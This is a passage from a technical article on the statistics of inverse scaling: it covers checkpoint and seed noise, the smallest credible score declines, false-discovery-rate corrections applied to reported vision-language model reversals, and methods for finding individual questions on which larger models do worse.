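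Loss spikes are the other common cause. The training loss jumps, and scores may drop with it. Many runs recover, but the two failed runs in PolyPythias (van der Wal et al.) did not. Anyone reporting a decline should plot the loss and the learning rate beside the score. If a dip coincides with a spike, restarting from a checkpoint before the spike with the remaining text in a new order is worthwhile. If the dip disappears, the particular batches probably caused it. If it returns in several restarts, the cause more likely lies in the recipe or in the earlier part of that run. Restarting takes much less compute than training from scratch, but every branch shares the original seed's early training.

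### Signal and noise

When someone has trained each size once, the scatter among the last checkpoints can serve as a rough guide to the missing seed noise. The main evidence for this comes from Heineman and colleagues, who wanted to know which benchmarks are reliable enough for choosing between training recipes on the basis of small models. They define two quantities for a benchmark:

**noise = standard deviation of one model's final checkpoints / their average score**

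**signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score**

The signal is the spread in scores across different models trained with similar amounts of compute. Dividing a spread by the average score makes benchmarks with different scoring scales comparable. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal spread divided by the noise spread.

The test of the signal-to-noise ratio used models trained on 25 different collections of text and measured how often the better of two small models was also the better of two larger ones trained on the same texts. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed (R² = 0.63), while signal and noise separately were poor predictors. The ratio can also show where a reversal claim is hopeless. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, it was 8.7 for models comparable to one with 1.5 billion parameters but only about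 2 for models comparable to one with 32 billion. At the larger scale, the best and worst models were only about two standard deviations of checkpoint noise apart, so a small gap between any two of them would be very hard to interpret.

A longer test does not necessarily have less checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to write a benchmark of about 30,000 questions. Scores on that benchmark fluctuated more than scores on a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions.

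They then tested whether checkpoint noise could replace measurements that require more compute. They trained ten models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights, and ten that differed only in the order of their training data. For each benchmark, they compared the spread of scores across runs with the spread across the final checkpoints.

| Source of variation | R² with final-checkpoint noise |
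|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.82 |
| Data order | 0.86 |
| Checkpoints over the whole run | 0.95 |

Benchmarks that fluctuate a lot at the end of one run are therefore also where separate runs disagree most. This makes sense if many of the questions are close calls for the model, since a small change in the weights, from another thousand training steps or another seed, can then change the answer.

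A high R² means that the two kinds of noise rise and fall together across benchmarks, not that they are equal. It would be just as high if seed noise were three times the checkpoint noise on every benchmark. A rough comparison of two studies suggests that the ratio varies. The seed standard deviations from Madaan and colleagues are 0.3% of the average score on HellaSwag, 2.0% on ARC Challenge and 1.1% on TriviaQA. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an openly released model, Heineman and colleagues report checkpoint noise of 0.3%, 1.4% and 0.3%. The seed figures are one to about three and a half times as large. Part of the difference may come from the models, which had very different amounts of training. The seed figures also include some checkpoint noise because each is based on single checkpoints.

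Measuring the scatter itself takes a fair number of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that, on most benchmarks, the standard deviation of a sample of 20 checkpoints had at least a 95% probability of being within 20% of the standard deviation of all 30. But those 20 were drawn from the same 30. For 20 new, independent checkpoints, the probability of coming within 20% of the true standard deviation is about 78%, and it is lower if the checkpoints are correlated.

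### What averaging the final checkpoints does

Averaging checkpoints makes a result depend less on exactly when training stopped. Heineman and colleagues averaged the final checkpoints of both the small and the large models, using the probability of the right answer as the score. On the average of all 30 tasks, this raised the agreement between the small-model and large-model rankings from 68.9% to 71.3% of pairs. Most individual benchmarks changed much less. On ARC Challenge, agreement rose from 94.5% to 94.6%, because there was little checkpoint noise to remove.

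The choice of checkpoint can matter much more on an unstable test. For each of their 12 comparisons, Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the bracket technique's effect both at the final checkpoint and averaged over all six checkpoints. The effect on their average over ten ordinary benchmarks never changed sign between the two measurements. The effect on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, changed sign in half of the comparisons. In one, a gain of 2.93 points at the final checkpoint became a loss of 0.28 points when averaged over all six. Someone who looked only at final checkpoints could have reported several grammatical gains or losses that the other checkpoints did not support.

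They call a gain stable if its average over the six checkpoints exceeds its standard deviation. If the checkpoints were independent, a technique with no effect would pass this test about 6% of the time, counting both gains and losses. With correlated checkpoints, it would pass more often.

Another method is to average the checkpoints' weights and test the resulting model. Wang and colleagues prefer this to averaging scores because averaged scores lag behind a model that is still improving, while a merged model approximates what the model would achieve after its learning rate had fallen. In their example, the merged model beat every checkpoint that went into it. Merging is useful for tracking progress, but the merged model is not the one the developer released. Comparing a merged small model with an ordinary large one could create a false decline. Treating both sizes the same way avoids this,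 and averaging scores is simpler for models that have nearly stopped improving.

Merging neighboring checkpoints reduces noise but does not remove it. Nishida and colleagues found that it lowered the standard deviation of their 13-billion-parameter model's overall score from 0.6 points to about 0.4. A moving average looks smoother than the original curve but contains no new evidence. If each point averages five checkpoints, neighboring points share four of them, so a test on the smoothed curve must account for even stronger correlation between points than in the original curve.

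### From checkpoint scatter to a minimum credible decline

Suppose a developer has trained one smaller and one larger model and tests both on 1,165 science questions. Across the final 20 checkpoints of each model, scores average near 60% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is close to the relative noise that Heineman and colleagues found on ARC Challenge for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. How far must the larger model's average fall below the smaller one's before the developer should believe in a decline?

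For this calculation, we assume that the developer chose this benchmark in advance, that the scores are no longer rising or falling steadily, and that the average correlation between checkpoints is 0.2. We also assume that the two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, which makes the item noise in their difference about 1.5 points. We treat seed noise as a bell curve of the same size in both models, with a standard deviation of either 0.8 points, the same as the checkpoint scatter, or twice that.

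Correlation between checkpoints makes averaging less effective. It also makes the observed scatter too small, because checkpoints that drift together stay close to their own average. The true variance of a checkpoint is about 0.8²/(1 − 0.2) = 0.8. The variance of the 20-checkpoint average is then 0.8 × (1 + 19 × 0.2)/20 = 0.19, six times the value calculated by assuming the checkpoints are independent. Doubling this for two models and adding the other variances gives the following thresholds for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

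| Noise included | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant decline |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, treated as independent | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| Checkpoints, correlated | 0.62 points | 1.2 points |
| Checkpoints and seeds | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Checkpoints, seeds and questions | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |
| The same, with seed noise twice as large | 2.8 points | 5.4 points |

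A decline of 1.5 points would not be credible evidence about the recipe, though it would look decisive to someone who considered only checkpoint noise. The threshold is 2.5 points for the recipe's performance on these particular questions. For questions of this kind in general, it is 3.8 points, or 5.4 if seeds vary more than checkpoints do. A gap below the threshold does not show that the two sizes perform equally well. Since the seed noise is a guess, it is better to report the threshold for several values of it than to choose the most convenient one.

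None of these thresholds protects against an outlier run. A run that went wrong early may score low at every later checkpoint, and those scores may be as close together as a good run's. The spread across checkpoints shows how much scores vary within a run, but not whether the whole run scores unusually low.

The bell-curve assumption also fails when runs split into successes and failures. In that case, a second run of the larger model lowers the chance of a false collapse, which extra checkpoints can't do. If one run in ten fails at either size, the chance that the smaller model succeeds while every run of the larger one fails is 9% with one run of the larger model and 0.9% with two.

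## Testing many tasks and controlling false discoveries

These thresholds apply only when the developer chose the benchmark in advance. Evaluators more often compare two models on every task they have and then look for declines. If the models are equally good on all 200 tasks, tests at the 5% level will still flag about ten reversals, and a report listing only those tasks would contain only false findings.

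Physicists had the same problem in the 1960s, when they searched for new particles by looking for bumps in histograms. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a program called GAME that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no new particle in them. The first experimenter to try it picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including the real one.

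### Two standards for false positives

The older standard limits the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 200 tests and a significance level of 0.05, a p-value must be at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025. The correction works for any dependence between the tests, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly easier thresholds. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

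Such strict control makes real effects hard to detect. For 10,434 tests, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.0000048. The smallest lead that gets a one-sided exact McNemar test below this cutoff is 18 discordant questions to none, which is nearly impossible on a task with 20 or 30 questions.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a different standard, the false discovery rate (FDR). If a researcher declares R results significant and V of them are false positives, the FDR is the average value of V/R over many repetitions of the study, counting V/R as zero when nothing is significant. The FDR equals the familywise error rate when there are no real effects, because any significant result is then false, and it is lower when some effects are real.

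The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR at a chosen level α. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

**p-value at rank k ≤ k × α/m**

Every result from rank 1 to rank k then counts as significant. The table applies this to invented p-values for reversals on ten tasks, with α = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under |
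|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | Bonferroni, Holm, BH |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.010 | 0.0056 | Holm, BH |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | BH |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0071 | BH |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | BH |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.010 | None |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.013 | None |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.040 | 0.017 | None |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | 0.025 | None |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.050 | 0.050 | None |

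The last p-value at or below its BH threshold is at rank 5, so the first five results are significant under BH. That includes rank 3, even though its p-value of 0.017 is above the threshold for that rank. Without correction, six results would be significant.

If a researcher accepts every p-value up to a cutoff t, this lets through at most m × t false positives on average. When R results pass, the estimated share that are false is m × t/R, and BH uses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below α. In the table, the estimate is 10 × 0.024/5, or 4.8%. This is an average for the whole list, so a result that barely passes is more likely to be false than the one at the top.

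Grosso and colleagues recommend FDR control for screening, when follow-up work will catch the false leads, and familywise control for a claim of discovery. By their advice, BH is suitable for deciding which of 200 apparent declines deserve a closer look. A claim that larger models are worse at one particular task should pass familywise control or be tested again on new data.

### A search through 10,434 comparisons

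Saxena and colleagues, whose search found the BLINK gap, list the discordant questions for every reversal they report, which makes their search a good case for these methods. Their 19 models come from four families: six from Qwen3-VL, eight from InternVL3.5, three from Gemma 3 and two from Molmo 2. Pairing every smaller model with every larger one in its family gives 15 + 28 + 3 + 1 = 47 pairs. The benchmarks consist of subtasks, such as Jigsaw, in which a model chooses the missing piece of a picture. Comparing all 47 pairs on each of the 222 subtasks with at least 20 questions gives 10,434 comparisons.

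Saxena and colleagues report a reversal whenever the smaller model has a net advantage of at least five questions. They found 375 reversals, or 3.6% of the comparisons. The table shows how many are statistically significant under different corrections. The Bonferroni and Holm results were recalculated from their listed counts.

| Correction | Number of tests counted | Cutoff for p | Significant reversals |
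|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.05 | 133 |
| BH over the reported reversals | 375 | 0.0072 | 54 |
| BH over all comparisons | 10,434 | 0.000077 | 16 |
| Bonferroni or Holm over all comparisons | 10,434 | 0.0000048 | 10 |

With 54 significant results among 375 tests, the BH cutoff is 54 × 0.05/375 = 0.0072. With 16 among 10,434, it is 16 × 0.05/10,434 = 0.000077. The second cutoff is about 94 times stricter, although both calculations use the same answers from the same models.

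Saxena and colleagues call the correction over all comparisons the more conservative of the two, but it is also the only valid one. BH assumes that when there is no true reversal, a p-value falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time. That assumption fails if someone has already used the same answers to select comparisons where the smaller model has a large advantage.

Suppose two models are equally good and disagree on ten questions. The smaller one wins at least nine of them with probability 11/1,024, so nine wins gives p = 0.011. But such a comparison enters the list of 375 reversals only if the smaller model wins at least eight, which has probability 56/1,024. Among those that do, the chance of a p-value of 0.011 or less is 11/56, or about 20%. BH over the 375 reversals treats that chance as about 1%.

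Filtering tests before a correction introduces no bias only if the filter is equally likely to remove true nulls at every p-value (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, *Filtering, FDR and power*, 2010). Requiring at least 20 questions per subtask can meet this condition, because the number of questions was known before any model answered them. Requiring a net advantage of five mostly removes large p-values, so it cannot meet the condition.

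### Why so few reversals are significant

The filter can't have removed any comparison with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. A lead of four gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625 if the split is 4 to 0, and a higher one if there are more discordant questions. The 133 results are therefore all the significant reversals among the 10,434 comparisons, a rate of 1.3%.

If the models in all 10,434 comparisons were equally good, a test with a true false positive rate of 5% would produce about 520 false positives. The exact test would produce fewer, because its real rate is only 1.1% with 10 discordant questions and 4.9% with 30. At an average rate of 3%, it would produce about 310. The 133 reversals are well below that number, but this does not show that they are all noise.

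That conclusion would be wrong because the larger model is usually better. If the larger model has a 65% chance of winning each of 30 discordant questions, the smaller one has only about a 1-in-2,500 chance of a significant lead. Comparisons like this contribute almost no false positives. To interpret the 133, we would need to know how many of the other comparisons are between equally good models. If there were 4,400, a 3% false positive rate would produce about 130 significant results even with no real reversals. If there were 1,000, it would produce about 30, so about 100 of the 133 would be real reversals.

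The 16 reversals that pass BH over all comparisons are harder to attribute to luck. If no comparison had a true difference, fewer than one p-value on average would fall below 0.000077.

BH may also have missed real reversals. *Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values* (2025) covers one-sided tests where many true effects go in the direction opposite to the one tested. BH still controls the FDR in this case but can lose a lot of power, because it counts thousands of tests that had almost no chance of producing a false positive. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) gives an example of 100 tests, two with p-values of 0.001 and 98 with p-values of 1. The Bonferroni correction raises each 0.001 to 0.1, which is not significant, even though the 98 values of 1 clearly show that most of the tests could hardly have produced a false positive.

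One remedy is to fix a limit such as 0.5 in advance, keep only the p-values below it, and divide each by the limit. This also uses the data to select tests, but the division compensates for that by raising every p-value kept, doubling it when the limit is 0.5. The method assumes independent tests, so it isn't directly suitable for comparisons that share models and questions.

### When the larger model wins

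The larger model is ahead in 74.8% of the comparisons, and in 5,000 of them it leads by at least five questions. When Saxena and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction, with BH over the same 10,434 comparisons, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478, about 155 times as many as the 16 significant reversals.

The BH cutoff becomes more lenient as more results qualify as significant. It is 2,478 × 0.05/10,434, or 0.012, for gains and 0.000077 for reversals, so a p-value of 0.001 is significant for a gain but not for a reversal. This is reasonable because there are thousands of similar findings for gains but not for reversals.

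It also means that researchers should not pool gains and reversals in one two-sided analysis. The thousands of gains would raise the p-value cutoff for every result, and a reversal might pass with a one-sided p-value as high as about 0.006. BH would still limit false positives to 5% of all findings on average, but 5% of 2,000 findings is 100, and most of those could be reversals. Researchers who want to make a claim about reversals should control the FDR among reversals separately.

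### Sixteen results and ten low scores

The 16 significant reversals are not all independent. Four of them compare the 30-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model to smaller models on Forensic Detection, where the task is to pick the real photograph out of four images. If the larger model scored low by chance, all four comparisons would be wrong. Similarly, three comparisons on driving questions depend on the largest Qwen model's score. Counting each larger model once per subtask leaves ten reversals.

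Some of these are also odd examples of reversals. When Saxena and colleagues reran Forensic Detection, the 2-billion-parameter InternVL model scored 23.5%, about what guessing would give, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.3%. The difference is certainly real, but it doesn't show that the larger model lost a skill, because the smaller one showed none.

Jigsaw gives the best evidence of a real reversal because it is the only subtask with significant reversals in two model families. On its 150 questions, Molmo 2's smaller model gets 31 more right than the larger one, which is a large part of its overall lead of about 80 questions on BLINK. In Qwen3-VL, the 4-billion-parameter model beats the 30- and 32-billion-parameter models by 36 and 33 questions, respectively.

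The re-runs also show that a small lead may mean little. When the same models answered the same questions in the same order on different hardware, with no deliberate randomness in their answers, the net advantage still changed by up to 11 questions. Nearly half of the 375 reversals (183) have a net advantage of only five to seven questions. But the six strongest BLINK reversals kept the same direction in all 17 re-runs, including 11 that changed the order of the answer options.

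### When tests share models and questions

The original proof of BH assumes that the tests are independent. The FDR is then α times the share of true nulls, so it is below 5% whenever some effects are real. The guarantee also holds under positive regression dependence, which roughly means that a low p-value on one true null never makes higher p-values on the other tests more likely. For one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics, the guarantee holds if no two statistics are negatively correlated.

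The vision-language comparisons don't meet that condition. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model answer the same questions, with independent errors of equal size. If the medium model scores low by chance, the small model's lead over it grows and the medium model's lead over the large one shrinks, so these two leads have a correlation of −0.5. The small model's leads over the other two have a correlation of +0.5, because both depend on the small model's score.

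Benjamini and Yekutieli worked out in 2001 what BH guarantees under any dependence at all. The FDR is at most α times the share of true nulls times the factor

**1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m**

For 10,434 tests this factor is 9.83, so BH at 5% guarantees only that the FDR is below 49%. To restore the 5% guarantee, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction runs BH at 0.05/9.83, or about 0.5%. On the listed counts, this leaves ten of the 16 reversals. Bonferroni and Holm leave the same ten and give stronger protection, so here the correction for dependence loses all the extra reversals that BH had kept.

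For two decades, many statisticians believed that BH controlled the false discovery rate (FDR) for all two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed statistics. Dobriban disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (July 2026), with a proof that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls, and a shared random factor pushes the null statistics one way and the statistics for the real effects the other way. For some values of this factor, BH finds more real effects and loosens its cutoff just when more of the null statistics are extreme. At a nominal level of 1%, the FDR is above 1.04%.

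That excess is tiny, but other constructions produce larger ones. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) gives a lower bound on the worst case.

| Nominal FDR | Worst case for two-sided tests is at least | Worst case for one-sided tests is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.36% | 1.83% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |

The one-sided figures matter more here because Saxena and colleagues use one-sided tests. The one-sided excess requires negative correlations, which their comparisons have. But it also relies on a precise arrangement of many statistics, and nothing suggests that results from vision-language models follow that arrangement. If the FDR were 8.1%, we would expect about 1.3 false positives among the 16 reversals instead of 0.8.

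These figures are minimums for the worst case, so they can't serve as a guarantee. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves that, under negative dependence, the excess stays within a small factor for any number of tests. The comparisons here mix negative and positive dependence. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, allow both if the correlations fade with distance in the list of tests. Their bound also stays finite for any number of tests, but for 10,000 tests at the 5% level it allows an FDR of about 15 times the nominal level when all nulls are true, even with very weak correlations. The 2001 bound, at 9.8 times, is still tighter for a study of this size.

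Dependence between comparisons probably affects how false positives cluster more than how many occur on average. Shang and Guo note that earlier work found weak dependence mainly makes the share of false positives more variable. If one model's bad luck affects several comparisons, a study might have no false positives in most repetitions and four in another. Readers can allow for this by checking how many different models and subtasks the significant results involve.

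### Thirteen subtasks in at least three families

Saxena and colleagues also argue from replication. If the tasks themselves cause reversals, the same tasks should show them across model families. Thirteen subtasks have a reported reversal in at least three of the four families, and one of them, Multi-view Reasoning (judging how a camera moved between pictures), has one in all four.

Some overlap between families would occur by chance. Reversals affect 54 of the 222 subtasks in Qwen3-VL, 76 in InternVL3.5, 21 in Gemma 3 and 20 in Molmo 2. If each family's reversals fell on subtasks independently and at random, about four subtasks would reverse in three or more families. Thirteen did, and a count that high would occur by chance only about 3 times in 10,000.

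Chance alone produces more reversals on some subtasks than on others, because a lead of five questions is easier to reach when the models disagree on more questions. If two equally good models disagree on ten questions, the smaller one leads by at least five about 5% of the time, compared with about 26% if they disagree on 60. All 13 subtasks with replicated reversals have at least 80 questions, four times the minimum for inclusion, so some of these reversals may recur mainly because the subtasks are long. A fairer calculation would shuffle the answers between models within each question and count how many subtasks then show recurring reversals.

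The standard for replication is also lenient. InternVL3.5 has 28 pairs of models, and a reversal in any one of them is enough for the family to count. With a minimum advantage of 10 questions instead of five, only four subtasks recur in three families. With a minimum of 15, only Jigsaw and Multi-view Reasoning do, and with a minimum of 20, none do. The families are not fully independent either, because their models answered the same questions and three of the four families use vision components from the SigLIP line.

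Replication does hold up well when the definition of a larger model changes. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Qwen's 30-billion-parameter mixture uses 3 billion per token, so it is arguably smaller than the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model that beats it at Jigsaw. When Saxena and colleagues kept only pairs in which the larger model uses at least twice as many parameters per token, 11 of the 13 subtasks still recurred. When they excluded all mixtures of experts, eight did.

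These results are good evidence that some visual tasks, most likely Jigsaw and Multi-view Reasoning, are more prone to reversals than others. They are much weaker evidence about the longer list, especially subtasks such as Emotion, where the largest advantage in any family is six questions.

### Choosing which tests to count

Every correction depends on the number of tests, which researchers have some freedom to choose. The table shows the results of applying BH at 5% to the counts from Saxena and colleagues, for several sets of comparisons that researchers could reasonably have planned in advance.

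| Comparisons included | Number of tests | Significant reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs on all subtasks | 10,434 | 16 |
| Only pairs in which the larger model uses at least twice as many parameters at a time | 8,214 | 8 |
| All pairs, on BLINK only | 658 | 16 |
| Smallest and largest model of each family, on all subtasks | 888 | 3 |

The full search finds nine significant reversals on BLINK, but a study of BLINK alone, with its cutoff of 0.0012, would have found 16. This isn't a flaw in BH, because a researcher who suspected in advance that larger models struggle with visual perception would have had a better reason to test BLINK and fewer chances of a false positive. But someone who searches all nine test sets, notices that BLINK has the highest rate of reversals, and then corrects only for the BLINK tests repeats the mistake of correcting only for the 375.

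Comparing the smallest model with the largest finds only three reversals, one each in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. This comparison is the most direct test of the claim that models get worse as they grow. Most of the additional reversals in the full search are dips in the middle of the size range or come from comparisons where the order of the models is debatable.

Leaving out Molmo 2, which has only two models, would cut the number of tests from 888 to 666, but it would also cut the number of significant reversals from three to one. The Qwen result on driving questions has a p-value of 0.000155. With Molmo included, it ranks third and passes its threshold of 0.000169. Without Molmo, it ranks second and misses its threshold of 0.000150. Fewer tests do not always help under BH, because each strong result makes it easier for the others to pass. A result this close to the threshold should be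 called borderline whichever set of tests the researcher chose.

The set of searches to correct for has no natural limit. Grosso and colleagues point out that a student might count the places searched in one analysis, while the head of a laboratory could count every analysis by every experiment there. Physicists normally correct for the search as published and rely on a very strict discovery threshold (a p-value of about 3 in 10 million) to guard against false discoveries from the searches they didn't count. Grosso and colleagues consider it essential for analysts to state which searches they counted.

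A workable rule in a search for reversals is to count every comparison that the researcher would have reported if it had shown a decline. That includes benchmarks, model pairs and prompts that the researcher tried and dropped. It excludes subtasks too small to test, provided the researcher set the minimum size without looking at the scores. To study a trend across model sizes, one trend test per subtask in each model family is better than a test for every pair. In this study, that would have meant at most 888 tests instead of 10,434, with far less overlap between them.

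BH also needs the complete list of p-values, including the nonsignificant ones. If a paper publishes only its significant reversals, readers can't repeat the correction with a different set of tests. An automated search that keeps adding hypotheses as it runs has no complete list, so it needs other methods.

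## Finding individual questions on which larger models do worse

A subtask score is still an average, and a rising average can hide questions that larger models answer worse. A 10-point gain could come from 10% of the questions going from always wrong to always right, or from 16% doing so while 6% did the reverse. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grouped questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, performance on the easy and hard groups at first moved in opposite directions, so the average over both could stay flat.

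An instance-level reversal is a question that larger models answer correctly less often than smaller models trained with the same recipe, averaged over seeds. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard method for finding such questions in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They pretrained BERT at five sizes, from Mini with 4 layers to Large with 24, using ten seeds per size. They fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 50 models per size and task. Most of their detailed results are for MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

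### Why one small and one large model are not enough

The obvious approach is to take one model of each size and list the questions that only the smaller one gets right. When Zhong and colleagues compared BERT-Base with BERT-Large this way, Base alone was right on 4.5% of the questions and Large alone on 7%. This comparison by itself doesn't show that the 4.5% are reversals.

But two Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of the questions, even though their overall accuracies differed by just 0.1 points. When their pretraining seeds also differed, they disagreed on 10.6%. If two equally accurate models disagree on 10.6% of questions, each is right where the other is wrong on about 5.3%. So replacing a Base model with another Base model would produce more apparent declines than replacing it with a Large one.

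Overall accuracy barely changes across runs because answers that flip from right to wrong nearly cancel those that flip from wrong to right. Its standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 points at every model size.

### The mixed-group baseline

To reduce noise from individual runs, Zhong and colleagues calculate the share of runs at each model size that answer a question correctly, then subtract the small models' share from the large models' share. A difference of −0.4 means that the large models were right 40 percentage points less often. Some differences will still be negative by chance, possibly many if there are thousands of questions.

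To find out how many, they build a baseline from the same runs. Group A contains half the small models and half the large ones, and group B contains the rest. Both groups have the same mixture of sizes, so any difference between them on a question is noise. The share of questions at or below a threshold such as −0.4 in the real comparison, minus the same share in the mixed comparison, is a lower bound on the share of questions that truly decline:

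**true declining share ≥ expected value of [observed share at or below t − mixed share at or below t]**

The inequality holds for every threshold t if all the runs are independent. To see why, split the runs at each size into two halves of k runs. For one question, let L and L′ be the numbers of correct answers from the two halves of the large models, and S and S′ the numbers from the two halves of the small ones. Then

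**observed difference = (L + L′ − S − S′) / 2k**

**mixed difference = (L + S − L′ − S′) / 2k**

The only change between the two lines is that L′ and S have swapped places. If the large models are at least as accurate on this question, L′ tends to be at least as high as S, so the swap tends to lower the result. The mixed difference is then at least as likely as the observed one to fall to t or below. On average, a question that does not decline therefore adds zero or less to the right side of the inequality. A question that does decline adds at most 1 to the right side and exactly 1 to the left. Averaging over all the questions gives the theorem. (In the published proof, one equation has its sign reversed and the last step names the wrong difference as the larger one, but the theorem is correct.)

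### Why shared pretraining seeds break the proof

The 50 runs per size are not independent, because every five fine-tuning runs share a pretrained model. Zhong and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose each small pretrained model has a 10% chance of answering some question correctly in all its fine-tuning runs, and otherwise fails in all of them. Every large pretrained model answers it correctly in 20% of its runs. The large models are then better on average, with 20% accuracy against 10%.

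Now suppose we have two pretrained models of each size and very many fine-tuning runs. There is a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that both small models are perfect, which makes the observed difference −0.8. The mixed difference can never fall below −0.5, because each group contains one large model that is right 20% of the time. At a threshold of −0.8, the baseline would therefore miss this false decline.

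They therefore combined the five fine-tuning runs from each pretrained model into one prediction. This left ten independent right-or-wrong outcomes per size, as the theorem requires, but it slightly changed the claim, which now describes ensembles of five runs. An ensemble can get worse with size even where single runs improve. In the example above, a majority vote of five fine-tuning runs would be right 10% of the time for the small models and about 6% for the large ones.

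### How many questions decline

The following results compare Mini with Large on MNLI, using the combined predictions.

| Threshold | Observed share | Mixed-group share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| −0.9 | 0.91% | 1 in 7 million | 0.91% |
| −1.0 | 0.48% | 1 in 49 million | 0.48% |

At a threshold of −0.4, 422 of every 10,000 questions appear to decline, and we would expect at most about 35 to do so by chance. At least 387 (3.87%) therefore truly decline, even though overall accuracy rises by about 10 points. A stricter threshold removes almost all the noise but also misses smaller declines. At −0.9, the chance baseline is tiny because a question that all the small models get right and all the large ones get wrong always produces a tie between groups that mix the two sizes.

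Zhong and colleagues also calculated bounds from all 50 runs per size, treating the runs as independent. These bounds are less rigorous, and the one for MNLI is higher than 3.87%, but they allow a comparison of the three tasks.

| Task, from Mini to Large | Gain in accuracy | Share that declines, at least | Share that improves, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9.5 points | 5.9% | 21.4% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 3.7 points | 3.6% | 10.7% |
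| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 2.0 points | 2.0% | 5.7% |

On QQP and SST-2, the share of questions on which accuracy fell was about as large as the overall gain in accuracy. Among questions on which Medium was about equally accurate, those with larger gains from Mini to Medium also tended to have larger gains from Medium to Large, though the correlations were at most 0.41 across the three tasks.

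The bound has a small upward bias because Zhong and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized it on the same data they used to compute it. They estimated the bias by choosing a threshold on one resampled set of pretrained models and applying it to another. The bias was about 10% of the bound for the decline from Mini to Large on MNLI, which would reduce 3.87% to roughly 3.5%. They describe 10% as about the maximum, but their table has values of up to 15% for neighboring sizes. Fixing the threshold in advance avoids this bias.

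The study's models were pretrained on shorter passages than the original BERT to save compute, and its Large models scored 3 points lower on MNLI than the original release. There might be fewer questions on which fully trained Large models do worse than smaller ones.

### Why Fisher's test needs more seeds

A more traditional method is to test each question separately. Fisher's exact test compares the number of correct runs at the two model sizes, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then selects the significant declines. Zhong and colleagues tried this too, choosing the false discovery rate that gave the best result. Both methods give a lower bound on the share of MNLI questions that decline.

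| Seeds per size | Lowest possible p-value | Mini to Large, mixed groups | Mini to Large, Fisher and BH | Base to Large, mixed groups | Base to Large, Fisher and BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1.9% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 6 | 1/924 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 1/184,756 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |

With two seeds per size, the strongest possible result is that both small models are right and both large ones are wrong. If size has no effect and two of the four runs are right, all six possible pairs are equally likely, so the p-value is 1/6, or 17%. At a false discovery rate of 25%, the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure would accept that p-value only if at least two thirds of all questions showed this pattern.

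Ten seeds allow much lower p-values, but only for extreme declines. A fall from 7 correct runs out of 10 to 2 out of 10 has a one-sided p-value of 0.035. This decline would pass BH only if at least 14% of the questions had p-values that low.

Fisher's test looks at one question at a time, so it has to allow for the possibility that the models are guessing on that question. The mixed groups show how common such questions are across the whole test set. On most MNLI questions, nearly every run gives the same result, so large differences rarely arise by chance, and a large observed difference is stronger evidence than Fisher's test alone would suggest.

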